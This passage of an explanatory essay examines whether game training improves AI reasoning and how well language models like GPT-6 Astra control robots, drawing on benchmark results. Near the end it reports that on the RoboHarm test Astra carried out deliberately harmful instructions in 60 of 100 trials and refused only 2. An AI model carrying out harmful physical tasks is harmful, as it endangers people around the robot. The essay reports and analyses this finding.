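Training on the two games together improved the score by 2.9 points, about as much as training on mathematics did, although the model practised no mathematics problems. The lead over MM-Eureka, 50.6 to 50.1, is too small to be meaningful. One of the three sets, MathVista, has 1,000 questions, so a score of 70% on it has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 points. Averaging three sets reduces the error, but not enough to distinguish the two scores.

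In geometry, Xie and colleagues report that their model beat MM-Eureka by almost 29 points. Nearly all of that lead comes from one of two tests, on which MM-Eureka scored 3.8% even though the original model scored 45.6%. A drop that large looks more like a problem with answer format than a loss of geometry ability. On the other test, MM-Eureka was slightly ahead.

### Why did the scores rise?

Practising a game might help an AI system with mathematics because the game teaches it something about space, gives it practice at solving multi-step problems, or simply adds more training.

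The version with random moves is good evidence against the last explanation. The model saw the same kind of game and still had to name moves, but its mathematics did not improve. Xie and colleagues had reason to check this because random rewards had improved some other models' mathematics.

Spatial knowledge probably contributed. Snake helped most with questions about coordinates and algebraic expressions, while Rotation helped more with angles and lengths. Removing the picture of the board also reduced Snake's gain from 1.7 points to 0.8, but removing the hints reduced it to 0.3. GPT-4o, another language model, wrote the hints, one of which was to find the nearest apple by adding the horizontal and vertical distances. Most of Snake's gain may therefore have depended on instructions to do mathematics, though differences this small could partly be chance.

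There is more evidence that AI systems benefit from general practice at reasoning than from practice in an environment. On questions about scenes of coloured blocks, game training raised the average from 55% to 82%, but MM-Eureka, which was not trained on games, reached 79%. Nearly all of the improvement is therefore possible without games. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics alone maintained or slightly improved scores in logic and coding.

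Games without any movement can help too. SPIRAL, a method from 2025, improved a model's mathematics by having it play Kuhn poker, a game with only three cards. *Stratagem* (2026), which builds on SPIRAL, found that training on several games was better than training on a single game in six of nine tests. The advantage on AIME 2024 was 6.7 points, or two more correct answers, since the contest has only 30 problems. *Stratagem*'s gains over SPIRAL were also largest in competition mathematics, and were only 1.6 points in science and 0.3 in coding.

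The rewards used in training seem to matter more than the game itself. Training the model to imitate answers to the same Snake problems made it nearly ten points worse at mathematics. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with imitation, using the same data and starting models. Skills learned through reinforcement learning carried over well to other subjects, while imitation sometimes made models lose earlier abilities.

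Reinforcement learning may also bring out abilities that a model already has. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) cites several studies that reached this conclusion for text-only tasks. Suppose a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts. In 50 attempts, it has a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9^50) of solving it at least once. Training that makes the successful line of reasoning more likely would greatly improve the model's score without teaching it anything new. If training on Snake works this way, it mainly helps the model use what it already learned from text and images.

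Practice may also improve a model's perception. A model that reads a diagram more accurately will answer more questions correctly even if it reasons no better. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that final scores alone cannot distinguish better perception from better reasoning.

The closest thing to a null result is *Odysseus* (2026), in which a model practised the video game *Super Mario Land* for tens of millions of steps. It got at least three times as far in the game as leading models did and also improved at related games. *Odysseus* reports that the model kept its abilities on general tests with images and text, but reports no gain in reasoning, even though the model had far more practice at moving around than Xie and colleagues gave theirs. The general tests were a check for forgetting, so they may have missed a small improvement. Researchers are also less likely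 to publish experiments that find no transfer, which probably makes transfer look more common than it is.

*GlyphBench* (2026) compares models trained on games, mathematics or code more evenly, by giving them the same reasoning problems. But its mathematics group practised on only 100 problems and soon levelled off, so it might have done better with a larger set.

### Easy paths and hard paths

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked how much the choice of training environment matters for reaching general intelligence. The easy paths hypothesis is that many environments would lead a powerful learning system to general intelligence. The hard paths hypothesis is that such environments are rare, and that in most environments training gets stuck at narrow skills.

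An environment can reward general intelligence and still make it hard to develop. Training usually works through small improvements, so a system may never develop general intelligence if the first steps towards it earn less reward than a specialised trick does.

Ngo took hard paths seriously because programs that mastered chess, Go and StarCraft were good at nothing else. Human evolution is weak evidence for easy paths, since only creatures whose environment produced general intelligence can ask the question. He also imagined giving other animals as many neurons as we have, without making their brains heavier or hungrier for energy. He expected that most species would still not evolve the ability to do advanced mathematics, even in a hundred million years, because their way of life wouldn't reward it. Large groups, long childhoods and skilful fingers may all have helped humans evolve general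 intelligence, and researchers might need a long time to find out which of these matter.

Progress since then suggests that easy paths exist for systems that start with human text. Ngo thought that training on text alone might well stall before models could reason. Developers did add reinforcement learning, but mostly on tasks such as mathematics and code, without having to recreate the conditions in which humans evolved. The resulting models have proved theorems that human experts had tried and failed to prove. This doesn't show that easy paths are common, because human text is a very unusual environment, full of reasoning that people have already done. Systems that started without it, such as the blind navigators and the Kempner foragers, acquired only narrow skills.

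This counts against the practical reading, since the route that has gone furthest in reasoning began with text. Its defenders can fairly reply that the alternative to starting with text has had far less investment. Most of the Kempner team's runs in its largest beach worlds took only about ten hours on a single chip. *Narrow and general intelligence* (Friston, Northoff and colleagues, 2026) includes a proposal by Sidney Pontes-Filho and colleagues to begin far below human level, with a randomly connected network, a body and an environment that reacts to it. If hard paths are the rule for systems without human text, more computing power would not be enough for such a project, because the researchers would also have to find one of the rare environments that lead beyond foraging.

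## Can models trained mostly on text and images go on to control robots?

Animals could move long before any of them could do mathematics, whereas language models learned to reason from human text before people connected them to robots. Someone who thinks reasoning depends on low-level skills would expect these models to find movement very hard, because they lack those skills.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and within weeks people had used it to slice cucumbers with a robot and to drive a car in a parking lot. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, quotes a doctoral student at Yale who thinks Astra is "not very useful" for robotics so far but says it has "kind of shocked people". In the best-known demonstration, described by the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 in *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), Astra painted the Golden Gate Bridge with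 a robot arm that cost about $150, using a camera to track its progress. It took five attempts to produce a good painting. People tend to share the successes, so tests with a fixed number of trials are better evidence.

### From a camera image to a movement

Suppose a robot arm has to put a red block in a bowl. A general model like Astra can control it in a loop:

1. Software sends the model the instruction, pictures from the robot's cameras and the measured position of the gripper.
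2. The model works out where the block is and writes a command, such as moving the gripper 5 centimetres left and 10 down.
3. Ordinary control software turns the command into movements of the joints.
4. The cameras take new pictures. The model checks whether the movement had the intended effect and writes the next command.

The third step takes some geometry. Take an arm with two segments, of lengths *a* and *b*, that moves in a vertical plane. If the upper segment makes an angle *α* with the horizontal and the elbow bends by a further *β*, the gripper is at

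*x* = *a* cos *α* + *b* cos(*α* + *β*), *y* = *a* sin *α* + *b* sin(*α* + *β*).

The software takes *x* and *y* as inputs and solves for the angles. For example, with two 30-centimetre segments, the gripper reaches a point 30 centimetres forward and 30 centimetres up when *α* is 0° and *β* is 90°.

Astra is much worse when it has to set a robot's joint angles itself. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, a report led by the Chinese company SenseTime, Cai, Wu, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested Astra on RoboDojo, a set of difficult simulated tasks. It succeeded 15.6% of the time when it chose positions for the gripper and 9.7% when it set the joint angles. On walking robots, separate software also handles balance and steps. 虎嗅网 reports that when Astra directly controlled a four-legged robot's walking, at 50 commands a second, it kept going for only five seconds because the model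 was too slow. Conventional software therefore supplies some of the low-level skill in these tests.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, also begins as a language model that can interpret images, but engineers then train it on recorded robot movements until it can produce movements. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the breakthrough to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. Williams explains that Google had trained it on 130,000 demonstrations. Given an instruction and a picture, RT-2 output numbers for the gripper's position and rotation. Its largest version produced only one to three commands a second, but some later VLAs are designed to work in real time.

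The demonstrations change a VLA's weights, whereas Astra adapts to a new robot only by using information people give it, such as technical descriptions, example movements or its own notes.

Astra could also write a control program in advance and let it run, as a human engineer would. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, compared the two approaches on a real two-armed robot. In the harder of his two tests, the robot had to pick up one of three objects by name and put it in the correct one of two containers. Astra's program succeeded in 6 of 20 scenes and failed almost every time on oddly shaped objects such as clamps, which it didn't account for. When Astra looked through the cameras and chose the movements as it went along, it succeeded in 18 of 20, at about $5 per attempt. That difference is too large to put down to luck. Being able to look again and correct mistakes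 helped, much as Brooks's robots relied on fresh sensing instead of a stored description of the room.

### Piano, chess and laundry

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested whether models could learn to use a whole body. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice episodes and could then keep only the files it had written, such as notes and code. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

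GPT-6.2 Astra, a November successor to the first Astra, did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes in playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without knocking a package out of place.

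No model got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 episodes, the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack. These two chores therefore account for at least 15 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 39 failures. A young child can put clothes into a washing machine but usually can't find a checkmate, which was another of the ten tasks, so Moravec's paradox still partly holds, even for a model that can walk.

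The difference seems to be how predictable the objects are. A piano key stays where it is and moves in one direction, so a model that has worked out the melody only has to put a finger in a series of known places. A shirt changes shape whenever the robot touches it. But GPT-6.2 Astra also did perfectly at fitting the part onto the cart, which takes some precision, so language models don't fail at everything involving contact.

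Another simulated test, RoboColiseum, compared general models with specialised robot controllers. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a promotional article, gives the results for four general models that used the same control software. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra practically tied, at 76.28% and 75.99%. The general models did far better than the specialised controllers at following instructions and understanding space. All four did worse than the specialised controller Paimon on general manipulation, which included opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

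One failure on RoboColiseum involved knowledge more than dexterity. A model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. After the researchers added a hint to grip the handles, the robot lifted the pot steadily with both hands. The training data must have included many descriptions of pots with handles, but the model didn't use that knowledge when choosing where to put the robot's hands.

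GPT-6 Astra also did better when it had a record of its earlier actions. With the record, it put a block into a box in all four layouts tested, compared with only two without it. In the other two, it picked up the block and then repeated the same unsuccessful attempt to place it. Four layouts are very few, but the behaviour resembles that of the early vending-machine agents, which lost track of a delivery and never recovered.

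### Near-perfect scores in simulation

Cai and colleagues tested how well Astra could do under generous conditions on 12 sets of simulated tasks. Before most of the tests, Astra studied the demonstrations normally used to train robot controllers and wrote itself a package of advice, reference movements and small programs. The researchers then froze the package. They also let Astra take up to ten times the usual number of steps.

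| Simulated tasks | Best earlier result (%) | Astra, usual limit (%) | Astra, up to ten times the steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of 9 to 16 actions with one arm (LIBERO-Ultra-Long) | 44.0 | 82.2 | 98.9 |
| Walking and handling objects with a humanoid (SIMPLE) | 92.5 | 97.5 | 98.8 |
| Precise work, often with two arms (RoboDojo) | 31.4 | 27.6 | 81.9 |
| Work with dexterous hands (Bench2Dex) | 25.5 | 25.6 | 61.5 |
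| Complete household activities (BEHAVIOR) | 14.8 | 37.0 | Not tested |
| Long trips with several stages (LHPR-VLN) | 5.3 | 25.4 | 28.9 |

The extra steps helped most where Astra could notice a mistake and try again, as in RoboDojo. They helped little on long trips, because when Astra got stuck on the way to one destination, it could lose track of its plan and wander. The earlier results come from runs within the usual limit, so only the middle column of Astra's scores can be fairly compared with them.

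The demonstrations also raised success within the usual limit on four of the humanoid tasks, from 70.8% to 90.8%. RoboLab, another of the 12 sets, has no demonstrations. Astra scored only 57.1% there, though the best earlier result was 42.9%.

A simulator also pauses while the model computes. RoboDojo's usual limit allows 8 to 76 seconds of movement, but Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing. Even in one of the easiest sets, where it nearly always succeeded, an attempt took almost an hour and used about a million tokens, which Cai and colleagues price at roughly a dollar.

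They also combined Astra with π0.5, a VLA that they had trained on RoboDojo. Without any demonstrations for Astra to study, the results were as follows:

| Who controls the robot | Success on RoboDojo (%) |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9 |
| Astra sets goals and π0.5 carries them out unchecked | 5.8 |
| Astra alone | 15.6 |
| π0.5 proposes movements and Astra checks them, four at a time | 25.8 |

Adding Astra's plans to π0.5 did not help, so a lack of planning was probably not what held it back. The improvement came from checking each proposed movement before the robot made it. When Astra could also use its package from the demonstrations, the combination reached 54.2%, but it used 19 million tokens, which cost about $19 by the same rule of thumb. On these tasks, Astra, which had learned mainly to reason, controlled the robot better than π0.5, which had been trained for robot control, and the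 two together did better than either alone.

### What changes on a real robot

Cai and colleagues then put Astra in control of eight real robots, from single arms to a humanoid. They gave it no demonstrations this time, only human-written information such as joint limits and, on some robots, good places to grip. A trial normally lasted up to an hour, and a person stood by with an emergency stop.

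Astra picked up rigid objects and put them somewhere else in 17 of 18 trials. One arm folded a cloth in two of four trials, and a wheeled robot completed nine of 23 navigation and search trials. Astra failed to insert a plug in all 11 trials, which were spread across three robots. With so few trials, the true success rate for plugs could still be as high as 24%, but that is far below the rate for picking things up. 虎嗅网 reported a similar result from an experiment in which Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20.

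Fine contact is hard partly because the robot's sensing is limited. A person pushing in a plug feels it catch on the edge of the socket, and someone with numb fingers finds the job much harder. Astra had mostly images to go on, and the gripper often blocked the view just when it was needed. Astra also had no direct measure of the strain its commands put on the robot. On one robot, the finger joints stalled during repeated attempts to grip and heated to 62 °C, at which point Astra's own safety limit interrupted the attempt.

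Poor sensing is probably not the whole explanation. When controlling a pair of dexterous hands, Astra failed all three trials in which it had to work out the finger movements itself, and succeeded in all three when people had written the grasping movements for it. The robot and the objects were the same, so Astra lacked the knowledge of how to shape a hand around a toy.

Mistakes also have worse consequences on a real robot. In simulation, Astra could fail repeatedly and carry on, but a real arm that pressed too hard on the table triggered a protective stop, which usually ended the trial. Overheating ended both attempts by another robot to collect flowers.

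Slowness may be the easiest of these problems to solve. In its runs with the humanoid, Astra spent about 90% of the time thinking, and a single object-handling trial took over an hour. If thinking alone became ten times faster, a 60-minute trial would take about 11 minutes, with 6 minutes of movement and 5.4 of thinking. That is still slow for clearing a table, but far quicker than the Stanford Cart.

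These comparisons change several things at once, since the real robots had no demonstrations to learn from, less time, and physical limits. Cai and colleagues separated some of these in a simulated apartment where the clock kept running and Astra again had no demonstrations. The robot had no real motors to overheat, but Astra still had trouble:

- It opened the refrigerator to put away some milk, started carrying fruit to the table, and left the door open for nearly eight minutes.
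- It pushed an unfamiliar tap instead of turning it, and the sink overflowed.
- It decided correctly to turn off the burner under an egg once the egg had set, but did so about 90 seconds too late, and the egg charred.

The few runs were chosen to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often such failures happen. But they make it likely that test conditions account for much of the gap between Astra's best simulated scores and its performance on real robots. A robot that does well only when its surroundings pause while it decides what to do, and when someone has already shown it the task, will do badly in a kitchen, real or simulated.

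Cai and colleagues mention four other tests on real robots, including one by Artificial Analysis with robot arms, that also reported unreliable results, long running times and high costs. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots, and that each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 in tokens. If one attempt in ten succeeds, each attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $11.50, so most of the time and money goes on failed attempts. A model that nearly always succeeded would be almost ten times cheaper per completed task, even if each attempt took just as long.

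Playground, a company that sells evaluations of robot controllers, calculates that this could happen within a year if progress continues at the pace it has kept since September. At the slower pace of the previous two years, the best model would complete only about a quarter of these tasks by then. Three months is a short basis for a one-year projection, but progress has been fast. On the tests Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in those three months.

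Good judgement doesn't automatically carry over from text to robots either. Cai and colleagues cite RoboHarm, a test in which people gave a robot arm deliberately harmful instructions. Astra refused in only two of 100 trials, completed the harmful task in 60, and did neither in the other 38, so its lack of skill may have prevented more harm than its refusals did.

### Did reasoning really come first?

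All this is evidence about models that learned to reason first only if those models did not also get a lot of robot training. Their developers could have included videos of robots, records of robot movements, or practice in simulators. OpenAI has published a summary of Astra's training content, as European law requires, but such a summary describes types and sources of data and could not by itself show how much any of them contributed to Astra's ability to control a gripper.

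Playground looked for indirect evidence by comparing 21 language models' robot ratings with their scores on coding tests. Models that were better at coding were usually better with robots too (rank correlation 0.81). That makes sense if robot skill is mostly a by-product of general ability, since these models control robots largely by writing code.

The newest models do better with robots than their coding scores predict. On Playground's scale, a lead of *d* points multiplies the odds of outscoring a rival on the same test by

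10^(*d*/400).

GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points above the prediction, which multiplies its odds by about nine, and Claude Fable 5.2 rates 190 points above it, which multiplies its odds by about three. These gaps change little after also adjusting for a general measure of intelligence. Playground believes the developers have begun to train their models specifically for robots, but it says its public results can't establish the cause. Better understanding of images or three-dimensional shapes could have the same effect. OpenAI had advertised the first Astra's skill at 3D modelling, which made people wonder whether it could control robots.

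In an early evaluation that Cai and colleagues cite, the first Astra ranked highest among the public entries on RoboDojo, while other leading language models succeeded in fewer than 2% of trials. General reasoning ability is therefore not enough by itself. Either Astra had relevant training that the others lacked, or a model needs a certain level of spatial ability before it can control a robot at all.

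One of Astra's successes is hard to explain as imitation of recorded demonstrations. It had to put a flower in a vase, but the gripper holding the stem blocked its own camera's view of the opening. Astra failed on a robot with one arm, but on a robot with two, it moved the free arm until that arm's camera could see into the vase, and then inserted the flower. People who steer robots to record demonstrations usually watch the scene with their own eyes, so they rarely move a camera to get a better view, and a model trained on their recordings would have few examples of this to copy. Astra could have learned to do this by trial and error in a simulator, but it could also have reasoned that it needed to see the opening.

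A developer could settle the matter by training two otherwise similar models, one with robot data and one without any, and comparing how well they learned to use a new robot. This would be expensive with a model of Astra's size. A cheaper test would be to compare the developer's older models from before and after it added robot data, using the same robots, but outsiders would need the developer to tell them when it added the data.

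### Slow, expensive and clumsy

Astra can do research calculations in physics but can't plug in a cable, so it is another counterexample to the strict reading unless its slow, assisted control of a robot counts as having low-level skills. Even if that does count, other counterexamples remain. The leading models that failed more than 98% of RoboDojo trials could write software and solve hard problems, and text-only models had already earned gold-medal scores in mathematics before that.

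Someone defending the view that high-level intelligence needs low-level skills could narrow the required skills to a few, such as recognising objects and knowing roughly where they are, and leave out dexterity and quick reactions. The robot tests can't rule out this narrower view for models that learn from images. But it would leave out most of what Brooks had in mind, since an agent that lets an egg burn while it thinks can't cope very well with a changing world.

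These tests don't contradict the inherited reading, because everything Astra did could draw on what people have written, photographed or demonstrated. Its trouble with plugs also fits that reading, since language models' ratings of words differed most from people's on movement. The reading explains which physical skills a model can pick up from people, but leaves open whether a model needs any of them for mathematics.

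Cost matters more for the practical reading. A factory that wants a robot to repeat one movement all day would be foolish to pay by the token for a general model to control each repetition. Williams reports that some roboticists also doubt such models will ever replace specialised controllers, because the models react slowly to sudden changes and are too large to run on board a robot, which might lose its internet connection. These are good reasons to build dedicated controllers, but the practical reading is about the best route to high-level intelligence, and a model that is too expensive for folding towels can still be the best way to produce new mathematics.

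The specialised controllers aren't evidence that starting with movement works better, either. RT-2 and the VLAs that followed it learned from text and images before engineers trained them on robot movements. The engineers started with models trained on internet data because those models could already recognise objects such as bananas. By November 2026, general language models held the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every controller designed for robots.
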